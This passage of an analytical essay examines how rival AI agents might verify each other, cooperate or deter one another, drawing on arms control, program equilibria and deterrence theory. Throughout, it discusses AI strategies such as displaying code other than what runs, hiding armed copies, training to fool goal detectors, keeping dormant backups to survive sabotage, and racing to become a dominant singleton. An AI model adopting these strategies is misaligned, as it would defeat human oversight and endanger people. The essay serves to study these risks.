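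It may be more honest to make humans a party to the agreement. The agents could accept a cap and let humans watch their data centers. In return, humans could promise, as the town council did, to check an archive's backups before any planned shutdown. Each side would then have something to lose if the agreement failed. A third AI could also inspect the data centers, but the agents would have to trust its aims, which might require reading its program.

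A simple device might be easier to trust than any inspector. Both agents could examine the design of a sealed meter that reported only whether a data center's power use was above or below the agreed level. Like the sensor for Soviet missiles, it would reveal very little else. But it would work only at sites the inspectors knew about, and it would not detect an agent that used more efficient software to do more work with the same power.

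Someone also has to decide what happens after a violation. The INF Treaty set up a commission where the parties could discuss complaints, but no judge to rule on them. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the dispute over the Russian missile, and the main remedy left to the United States was to withdraw. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis does not cover what happens after inspectors detect a violation.

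Strengthening an archive agent's rival would deter cheating better than fining the agent. Suppose two agents are each allowed 100 servers, and each keeps 60 and deposits 40 with a human custodian. If one agent hides 10 more, it has 70 against 60, which gives it about a 54% chance of winning at *m* = 1. If inspectors catch it, the custodian gives all 80 deposited servers to its rival, which then has 140, and the cheater's chance falls to 33%. Cheating would not be worthwhile if the chance of getting caught were above about 19%. The rival would gain from a false accusation, though the custodian would not, so the agents would need reliable evidence before anyone moved the servers.

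A treaty limiting stockpiles would not bind an agent that never signed it. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading AI powers form a "cartel", which would enforce common standards and impose stricter rules on everyone outside it. AI agents might reach the same solution, since a newcomer could upset any cap they had agreed on. A cartel made up only of AIs might see a human laboratory training a new model as such a newcomer.

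## AIs that can inspect each other's programs

Inspectors can count an archive agent's servers and still not know what it will do with them. Governments have the same problem, since they can count a neighbor's missiles but can't be sure what its leaders intend. An AI is a program, though, and another agent might be able to read that program before deciding whether to arm.

To see what inspection could change, suppose two greedy agents meet once, and each must either hold back or arm. Each gets 2 if both hold back and 0 if both arm. An agent that arms alone gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both arm.

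Suppose each agent submits a program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's code first. One such program holds back if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise arms. If both agents submit it, both programs hold back and each agent gets 2. An agent that switches to any other program makes its rival arm, so it gets at most 0. Since neither agent can gain by switching, the pair is a program equilibrium, a term the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Two programs that always arm are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes it possible for both agents to hold back but doesn't guarantee that they will.

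The identical-code rule is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program would make the other arm, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two archive agents from different companies would never match. An agent could keep a list of approved programs, but someone would have to check each one in advance. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

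### Programs that prove things about each other

Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It holds back if it can prove that its rival will also hold back, and otherwise it arms. As long as its proof method never proves anything false, FairBot will never hold back while its rival arms.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each holds back from arming only if it can prove that the other will hold back, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) put a version of this question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95% expected the proof search to fail, leading both programs to arm.

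In fact both hold back. The argument has four steps:

1. If there were a proof that both programs hold back, each program would find it and hold back.
2. Both programs can work this out from the code. They can therefore prove the statement "if there is a proof that we both hold back, then we both hold back."
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that a formal system able to prove "if this claim has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the claim itself.
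4. So there is a proof that both hold back. Both programs find it, and both hold back.

Real programs can't search forever, but the result still holds if each searches all proofs up to a large enough length. The two programs can also be in different programming languages, because the proof concerns only what they do.

Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw that FairBot holds back even against a program that always holds back. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which also checks that its rival would arm against a program that always arms. PrudentBot arms against a rival that always holds back and gets 3 instead of 2, but this is an improvement only for a greedy agent. A security seeker with the payoffs from the earlier table gets 10 from mutual restraint and 8 from arming alone, so FairBot suits it better.

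### When openness makes both sides arm

FairBot arms unless it finds a proof that its rival will hold back. A more trusting program would hold back unless it found a proof that its rival would arm. Critch and colleagues proved that two of these programs both arm if their search is long enough, even though each is more trusting than FairBot. The four steps above also work with "arm" in place of "hold back". If there were a proof that both programs arm, both would find it and arm, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

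Critch and colleagues left open what happens when a suspicious program meets a trusting one. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this question for one proof system and checked the result by computer.

| Programs that meet | What they do |
|---|---|
| Two suspicious programs | Both hold back |
| Two trusting programs | Both arm |
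| One of each | The suspicious one arms and the trusting one holds back |

Limiting the length of the proof search can change the result. Critch and colleagues describe a trusting program that checks only proofs of up to 10 characters. No useful proof is that short, so the program holds back even against one that always arms. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof that the other program will arm, and arms too. Two trusting agents could therefore hold back for years because neither could prove anything about the other, then arm once they could understand each other's code.

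Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first switch from the trusting policy to the suspicious one. Archive agents should probably do the same. The suspicious policy also favors agents whose code is easy to read. A peaceful agent could still face an armed neighbor because its code was too complex for the neighbor to prove anything about it.

### Running a rival's program instead of reading it

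An agent could also run its rival's program and copy whatever it does. But if the rival's program does the same, each run starts another and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with a program that holds back immediately with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise runs its rival and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, one of the nested runs eventually holds back without looking further. Every run above it copies that choice, so both programs hold back. This takes 20 runs on average if *ε* is 5%, and 100 if it is 1%. Against a rival that always arms, the program holds back only with probability *ε*. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

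With the payoffs above, a rival gains nothing by arming more often as long as *ε* is below two-thirds. Each extra percentage point of arming adds 0.01 to the rival's payoff, but it also makes the program arm (1 − *ε*) percentage points more often, which reduces the rival's payoff by 0.03 × (1 − *ε*).

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and FairBot can also cooperate with each other. An archive agent that runs its rivals' programs could therefore cooperate with one that proves things about them.

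Three agents are harder to handle because each run might have to start two more, so the number of runs can grow without end. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) designed programs that work in more cases, particularly if all of them can see the same random numbers. They proved that without those shared numbers, programs that run each other can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

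### Revealing only what a deal requires

An agent that shows its whole program may also show how to attack it. In the earlier example with 100 software flaws, an inspection that helped the neighbor find more of them raised the number open to attack from 25 to 45. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have proposed conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals information only if its rival does too, and only as much as a deal requires.

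Suppose two greedy agents are bargaining over 100 servers, and a fight would destroy 20 of them. As in the earlier bargain between humans and an AI, each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so no division can satisfy both. If they compared their defenses, they would learn that the odds are even, and both would accept 50.

But suppose seeing the first agent's defenses would also show the second how to get past them, raising its chance of winning to 80%. The second agent would then expect 64 servers from a fight and would refuse an equal split. The first agent therefore has good reason to keep its defenses secret, even though an exchange could prevent a fight.

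With conditional disclosure, the first agent's program first checks the second's. It reveals its defenses only if the second program will also reveal its own and then accept a division based on the true odds of winning, whatever else it learns. Information about weak points would reach only a program already bound not to use it. The agents could also disclose less, for example by revealing their odds of winning but not the location of their backups.

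Each agent's disclosure depends on the other's, so the agents could get stuck waiting. A small chance of disclosing without waiting can prevent this, much as it does for programs that run each other.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that this method requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical. The agent behind a program might also read the other agent's secrets and use them after the deal. The agents could run both programs on a sealed machine that outputs only the agreed division and then erases everything else. But they would have to trust the machine, and a flaw in it could expose them both.

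An agent with a bounded goal has to disclose less. Suppose an archive agent needs 20 of 100 servers. To divide the servers peacefully, its neighbor needs to know only that the archive agent will stop at 20, not who would be likely to win a conflict over them.

### A successor that serves both

Two rivals could avoid having to read each other's existing programs by building a new program together. Clifton suggested a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. In the fullest version, both agents design the successor, watch it being built, give it all their resources and then shut down, so neither has to prove what its own program would have done.

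Suppose each archive agent has 100 servers and needs 20. Their successor would have 200 servers and need only 40 to protect both archives. Two greedy agents would have to bargain over how to divide the successor's effort, but almost any division would satisfy the archive agents. The successor would have to choose between the archives only in an emergency that threatened both.

The agents have to compare this with what would happen if they didn't build a successor. If there is a 20% chance that they will fight, and each archive has an even chance of surviving a fight, then each archive has a 90% chance of surviving without a successor. Building one is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of it losing a given archive is below 10%. Salib's doubts about whether an AI could give a more capable AI the right goal also apply here, so two agents that both expect to remain at peace might reasonably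 decide not to risk it. The successor could be quite simple, though, since guarding files doesn't require an AI more capable than its makers.

The handover is also dangerous, because an agent that gives up its servers first is defenseless if the other keeps its own. The agents could each transfer ten servers at a time, so that neither has ever given up many more than the other. Either agent might also hide a flaw in the new program's design that would later give it control. The other agent would have to understand the program thoroughly to find such a flaw, though it would at least have had a say in making the program easy to understand.

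### Unreadable networks, hidden programs and later changes

Most advanced AIs today are neural networks. Their behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* says that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. In that case, FairBot would find no proof and would arm.

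Running a network is much easier than proving things about it, so Oesterheld's approach looks more practical. But the rival would need a working copy of the network, which it could also use to search for weaknesses. The test works only if the network can't tell when it is being simulated, because otherwise it might hold back in simulations and arm in the real meeting.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that this kind of trick can cancel out the benefits of transparency. Suppose each agent can always replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to its rival. Then the only stable outcomes in which neither agent chooses its program at random are those that would be stable if neither could see the other's program. Two greedy agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore both arm. Two security seekers in a Stag Hunt can still both hold back, but inspecting each other's programs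 does not help them reassure each other.

The same result applies when the code an agent shows is not the code it runs. An archive agent could display a short, peaceful program while a different one controls its servers. Its neighbor would have to check the machines as well as the code, which brings back the problems of hardware inspection. Even if the agent were running the displayed program, it might have an armed copy on a server elsewhere.

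Partial information about a rival's program can be enough for cooperation if it is hard to fake. Duclaux and colleagues modeled eight simple programs that each received only clues about which of the others it faced. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the rival's identity that the clues removed. Each program held back if it assigned enough probability to facing a rival it would cooperate with.

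| Probability a program requires before it holds back | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% or 14%, depending on the kind of clue |
| 80% | 48%, with clues about how the rival behaves |
| 100% | 100% |

At the middle level of caution, no stable outcome was fully cooperative at 47% transparency, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 48%. Improvements in inspection might therefore have no effect until one small improvement makes peace possible. These figures depend on the eight programs, so they are weak evidence of where the threshold would be for real AIs. Duclaux and colleagues call the gap between their programs and large neural networks a major obstacle to applying the theory.

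An agent might also change within hours of being inspected, so monthly inspections would show very little about what it will do next week. An agent could promise never to change, but then it couldn't repair new software flaws. It might be better to freeze only the part that decides whether to arm and let the rest keep improving. This requires the frozen part to be separate from the rest, which it usually isn't in a neural network.

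### Reading aims from a network's internals

In theory, researchers could identify a network's goals by studying the numbers inside it. Salib wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to determine which subgoals a given AI had developed. Duclaux and colleagues expect this kind of work to help agents reason about one another, but in 2026 they still don't describe it as a finished tool.

An imperfect detector of greedy aims could still be useful. Suppose an archive agent thinks there is a 40% chance that its neighbor is a security seeker, and it has a detector that passes 95% of security seekers and 5% of greedy agents. If the neighbor passes, the chance that it is a security seeker rises to about 93%, well above the 71% needed for restraint in the earlier example.

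But greedy agents would have a strong reason to train themselves to pass inspection. If half of them learned to, a neighbor that passed would be only 56% likely to be a security seeker, and the agent should arm again. Developers can test a detector on AIs whose aims they chose, but a rival may have spent months learning to fool it.

Two agents could still arm out of fear even if a perfect detector showed that both want only to guard their archives. Each also has to know that the other will hold back once it feels safe. FairBot addresses this more directly by checking what the rival will do rather than what it wants.

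### Language models that read and write programs

Language models can already play games with visible programs, although the programs are much simpler than the models. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such code. They gave the models 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.

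The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% of the time when they had replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that made random choices, which could be a problem for an agent trying to read Oesterheld's program. An error rate of about one in six also seems too high for a guardian whose archive depends on the answer. Models have improved considerably since then, but rivals might write much more confusing programs.

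Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. In each of ten rounds, a model could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the new program could read the opponent's current code while playing. The researchers told some models to maximize their own payoffs, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

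The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents more often than the others did, but did not do substantially better. The honest models lost slightly when they faced the other two kinds. Their programs mostly defended themselves, which is roughly how a security seeker should play.

The researchers also used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of model would spread if successful ones became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either honest or deceptive models could take over and remain stable. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the models that simply maximized their payoffs took over. So even fully visible code didn't reliably favor honest agents in this experiment.

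The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round. Later, the models responded mainly to what had happened in earlier rounds. Two archive agents might not get the chance to learn from earlier rounds, because the first mistake could destroy an archive.

The experiment does suggest one way to deal with networks that can't be read. Each network wrote a short program to act for it, and its opponent could read that program without understanding the network. An archive agent could similarly give a short program sole control over its purchases of servers. The program might limit the agent to 20 servers unless its neighbor holds more. Accepting this limit would help signal that the agent is a guardian, since a greedy agent would give up much more by doing so. The neighbor would still have to make sure that the network couldn't bypass the program.

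### What two security seekers would have to show

For each agent to prove its intentions to the other, each would have to understand the program that decides whether the other arms. Each program would also have to be the one actually running, control every server and copy its agent could use to attack, and stay the same until the next inspection.

Both agents would also need a policy of holding back when they find good evidence that the other is peaceful. If each looked only for evidence of danger, both could end up arming, as the two trusting programs did. They could share the evidence through conditional disclosure, so that neither exposed its weak points to a neighbor that was still free to attack.

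The agent doesn't need perfect evidence that the four conditions hold. Suppose each is equally likely to hold, independently of the others, and the neighbor will arm if any of them fails. With the payoffs from the earlier table, the agent must be about 71% sure that its neighbor will hold back, so each condition must be about 92% likely. If defeat were worse and the agent had to be 91% sure, each would have to be nearly 98% likely.

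A dormant backup lowers these requirements. In the same example, it reduces the confidence an agent needs to one-third, so each condition has to be only about 76% likely. Two weather archive agents with good backups might therefore trust each other long before anyone can read a neural network's aims. Two agents guarding statues would need much better inspections, because neither could recover from a mistake.

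## Nuclear deterrence, balance of power and a single dominant AI

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could not read each other's plans the way one AI might read another's program, and they never trusted each other much. They still avoided nuclear war, largely because each could have used the weapons that survived a surprise attack to destroy the other's cities. Such retaliation is called a second strike. If two archive agents could rely on a similar ability to retaliate, they might be able to stop arming without trusting each other.

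James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, takes from Schelling the central point that a nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. If 400 warheads are certain to survive and reach their targets, they can deter an enemy that has 4,000, even though 400 against 4,000 is a losing position under the ratio formula. In the 1960s the American defense secretary Robert McNamara estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy hardly any more. A state that wants only to deter an attack can therefore stop building at some point, even if its rival continues.

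*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic of a first strike as a formula. Let *V* be what a successful strike is worth to the attacker, *I* the cost of launching it, *D* the damage from retaliation, and *π* the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. Striking is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, a strike with a 90% chance of disarming the enemy is worthwhile for any prize worth more than 122. With a 10% chance, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. An archive agent wants nothing its neighbor owns, so its only prize is the extra safety of having no neighbor. That should make it easier to deter than a greedy agent, provided it already believes it is fairly safe.

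### Why arsenals kept growing

Both superpowers built far more than 400 warheads. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in the 1960s, and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in the 1980s. One reason is that deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive a first strike, and fewer would survive as the enemy's weapons improve.

Each side also aimed many warheads at the other's missiles, hoping to limit the damage if war came. These warheads added little to the threat against cities, but they gave the other side a reason to build more missiles. Missile defenses would have had a similar effect, because each side would have needed more warheads to get through them. This is partly why the two countries restricted such defenses by treaty in 1972. Deterrence required only enough weapons to retaliate, but each side wanted more so that it could disarm the other.

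### Twenty copies of an archive

Suppose a strike destroys any one site with probability 0.9. An archive kept at one site survives 10% of the time. If the agent keeps copies at 20 independent sites, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. As with missiles, the agent needs more sites if its rival's attacks improve:

| Chance that a strike destroys a given site | Sites needed for about an 88% chance that one survives |
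|---|---|
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 20 |
| 95% | 41 |
| 99% | 210 |

Since extra copies of the files threaten nobody, even 210 sites might not alarm the neighbors.

A flaw that all the copies share removes this protection. Suppose all the sites run the same software, and there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that lets an attacker destroy them all at once. The archive's chance of surviving with 20 sites falls to 79%, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 90%. The agent would be safer using two independently written systems. If each had an independent 10% chance of such a flaw, 22 sites on each system would give the archive a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 89% for 44 sites on a single system.

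An agent that survives an attack may still be unable to retaliate. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens damage afterward. Extra copies of the archive deter only by denial. To punish an attacker, the agent would need surviving machines, perhaps several, that could strike back. If it needed five, 20 sites would leave enough only about 4% of the time. It would need 78 sites for a 90% chance, and its neighbors would reasonably see that many armed sites as an arsenal.

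Good backups also make a greedy owner harder to punish, as fortifications did for Germany in the 1930s. Each superpower worried about the other's missile defenses for roughly the same reason.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* casts doubt on whether second strikes would work at all in a race between states to build AGI. It assumes that the winner would dominate its rival in every area, and that everyone would be ruined if the winner lost control of its AI. Fearon disagrees, arguing that to preserve its ability to retaliate, a state could disconnect its nuclear controls from outside networks, make some decisions by coin flip, or smuggle weapons into the attacker's country in advance. An attacker would have to get an enormous number of things right in a strike it could never properly test.

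Some of this would help an archive agent, since a rival can't predict where the agent will put a copy if the agent chooses the site at random. However, attacks on software are easier to rehearse than attacks on submarines, because a rival with a copy of the archive's software could practice on it thousands of times.

Whether a rival attacks also depends on what it believes. Mueller warns that a state might attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Similarly, a backup can't deter a rival that doesn't know it exists, so the agent should probably announce how many copies it has but keep their locations secret.

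### How much power is enough?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states mainly want enough power to keep their position. If one state gathers much more than that, the others arm or ally against it. John Mearsheimer disagreed in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argued that a state can't know how much power is enough, partly because it has to guess how strong its rivals will be in ten or twenty years. It is safest when it is too strong for anyone to challenge. In his theory, states that want only to survive therefore behave much like greedy ones.

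The Cold War provides evidence for both views. The superpowers' huge arsenals fit Mearsheimer's, while China was content for decades with a few hundred warheads, as Waltz would have expected.

Mearsheimer thought that oceans prevent practically any state from dominating the world, so great powers settle for dominating their own region. Because software can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second, his theory predicts that an AI able to grow quickly will try to dominate everyone once it has a good chance of succeeding. Waltz's theory predicts that such an AI will hold back because it expects the others to unite against it.

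This restraint depends on the others uniting in time. Suppose five AIs have 100 units each, and one starts doubling its stock every week while the others stay the same. The other four have 400 units together, so under the ratio formula with *m* = 1 they would win two-thirds of the time if they attacked after one week. After two weeks the odds are even, and after three weeks the growing AI would win two-thirds of the time. If the four need a month to agree to attack, the growing AI has little reason to fear them. If it doubled its stock only once a year, they would have two years before the odds were even.

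### One AI or several

In *The Polarity Problem* (2023), the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether a single AI or several will end up shaping the future. In their simplest model, the first power-seeking AI prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defense as soon as it can. The first AI wins if

attack time < lag + defense time,

where the lag is how much later the second AI starts. The time an AI takes to become dangerous drops out, as long as it is the same for both.

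Suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defense takes 50, and the defender starts 51 days after the attacker. The attack is ready on day 100, one day before the defense. If scarce resources make both tasks take 50% longer, the attack is ready on day 150 and the defense on day 126, so both AIs survive. Limiting the computing power available to AIs might therefore make it less likely that one takes over.

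Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the AIs choose what to do. They conclude that the first AI will almost always attack unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty. One of their suggestions is to give AIs bounded goals, so that victory adds little to what they could achieve without it.

This works less reliably for an agent whose goal is to keep something safe. Suppose the archive has a 90% chance of surviving if its agent leaves a rival alone, 99% if the agent attacks and wins, and 70% if it attacks and fails. The agent should attack if its chance of winning is above 69%. If good backups raise the archive's chance of surviving without an attack to 98%, the agent needs to be about 97% sure of winning. But if the backups also raise the archive's chance of surviving a failed attack from 70% to 97%, the agent only needs a chance of winning above 50%.

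In that last case, attacking improves the archive's odds by only 0.8 percentage points, even if the agent has a 90% chance of winning. A small concern for its neighbor could therefore be enough to stop it.

Having more AIs also discourages attacks, because a would-be ruler has to beat them all. An AI with a 95% chance of beating each of ten rivals would have only about a 60% chance of beating all ten if the outcomes were independent. They wouldn't be independent if all ten ran the same software. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favor AIs with different designs, though they warn that this variety could make the AIs harder to align with human interests.

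They also think that an AI unsure whether it is ahead will be more likely to defend than attack. The inspections that help security seekers trust each other could therefore make an attack more likely, since an agent that reads its neighbor's program may learn that the neighbor is far behind. The agents could reduce this danger by revealing their aims but not their progress.

### A world with no rivals

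If one AI defeated or outgrew all the others, it would become a singleton. (A world government could also be one.) A singleton ends the security dilemma because no one is left to respond to its precautions, but it may keep accumulating resources, as Bostrom's guardian does.

Everyone else would lose the ability to resist the singleton, correct its mistakes, or make it keep a promise. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a state that won the race to superintelligence could turn international anarchy into a hierarchy, and that an AI outside human control might end up at the top instead of that state.

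Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several AIs to one ruled by a single AI. If each new AI had a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single ruling AI would have a 10% chance of being friendly. With many AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and humanity could form alliances with others. But humans could become casualties of long wars between AIs.

Two archive agents have less to fear from each other's rule, since the winner would need few resources to spare the loser's archive. But the loser would have to rely on the winner sparing it forever.

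An agent that must guard something forever may still prefer that gamble to deterrence. Rendall and colleagues consider it nearly certain that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. If deterrence between ten archive agents had a 0.5% chance of failing each year, and failure would destroy every archive, each archive would have a 61% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting two.

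If the agents instead raced to become a singleton, each might have a 10% chance of winning, and the winner might have a 50% chance of permanently sparing the other archives. Each archive would then have a 55% chance of surviving. An agent whose job ended after a century would do better with deterrence, while one whose job lasted more than about 119 years would do better to race. If all ten agents built a shared successor together, they could create a singleton without a race and have some say in what it protected.

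### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to prevent any state from gaining this kind of power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could begin covertly, continue with open cyberattacks, and end with physical attacks on data centers.

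In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics. They say that a huge fleet of AIs developing the next generation of AI without humans, for example, should provoke sabotage. They argue that such projects are easy to disrupt because the data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile.

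In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks some features of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, visible, and usually traceable to one country, and retaliation is very likely to succeed. AI progress comes in small steps, so a rival might never find a clear moment to act. The rival might also fail to see the progress, a problem that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* emphasizes.

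Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM stops a project before it succeeds and doesn't depend on retaliation, so the saboteur can remain anonymous. They also argue that vague limits can deter. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks might provoke a nuclear response, yet no country has taken down the American power grid.

This reply is persuasive about attribution, but stopping a project deters less than punishing a state for it. Suppose a state would gain 100 if its project succeeded and lose 10 if it were sabotaged. The state should race unless the chance of sabotage is above about 91%. If it would instead lose 1,000, as it might in a nuclear war, a chance of punishment just above 9% would be enough to deter it. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, makes the related objection that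 a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still be useful against a state determined to race, because the state would have to spend resources protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions. That is a good argument for using sabotage to delay a rival, but in making it they concede that some rivals would keep going.

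The timing is also in dispute. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, points out that for the scheme to work, rivals must be able to detect a certain level of progress and step in before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system. Abecassis argued that self-improving AIs might get from that level to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if those projections proved wrong.

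A state might also be too frightened to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer to risk American dominance rather than attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

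Other proposals rely more on resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' new weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. But Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

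### If the rivals are AIs

AIs might be able to combine these approaches. Two archive agents could spread protected copies of their files widely while leaving their large computing clusters open to sabotage. Each archive would then be safe, but neither agent could easily gain enough power to dominate the other. This works best for agents with bounded goals, which don't need large clusters for anything else.

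Sabotage can also work where fines would not. Disabling an archive agent's spare servers stops it from using them against its neighbors, even if it doesn't mind losing them.

Having to prepare sabotage in advance is a bigger problem between AIs than between states. If a breakout takes three days, as in the earlier example, the neighbor has no time to find a way into the agent's systems once the breakout begins. It must already have working break-in programs, perhaps hidden in those systems. A program that can shut down a cluster might also be able to erase an archive, so this preparation would look very much like preparation for an attack.

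Sabotage is also more threatening to an AI than to a state. A government survives the loss of a data center, but an AI that runs only there does not, and its archive may be left unguarded. Such an agent would have good reason to strike first if it expected sabotage. A dormant copy elsewhere would reduce this incentive, but the copy could restart the build-up as soon as it found new servers. The neighbor would then have to keep sabotaging it or agree with it on limits that both could verify.
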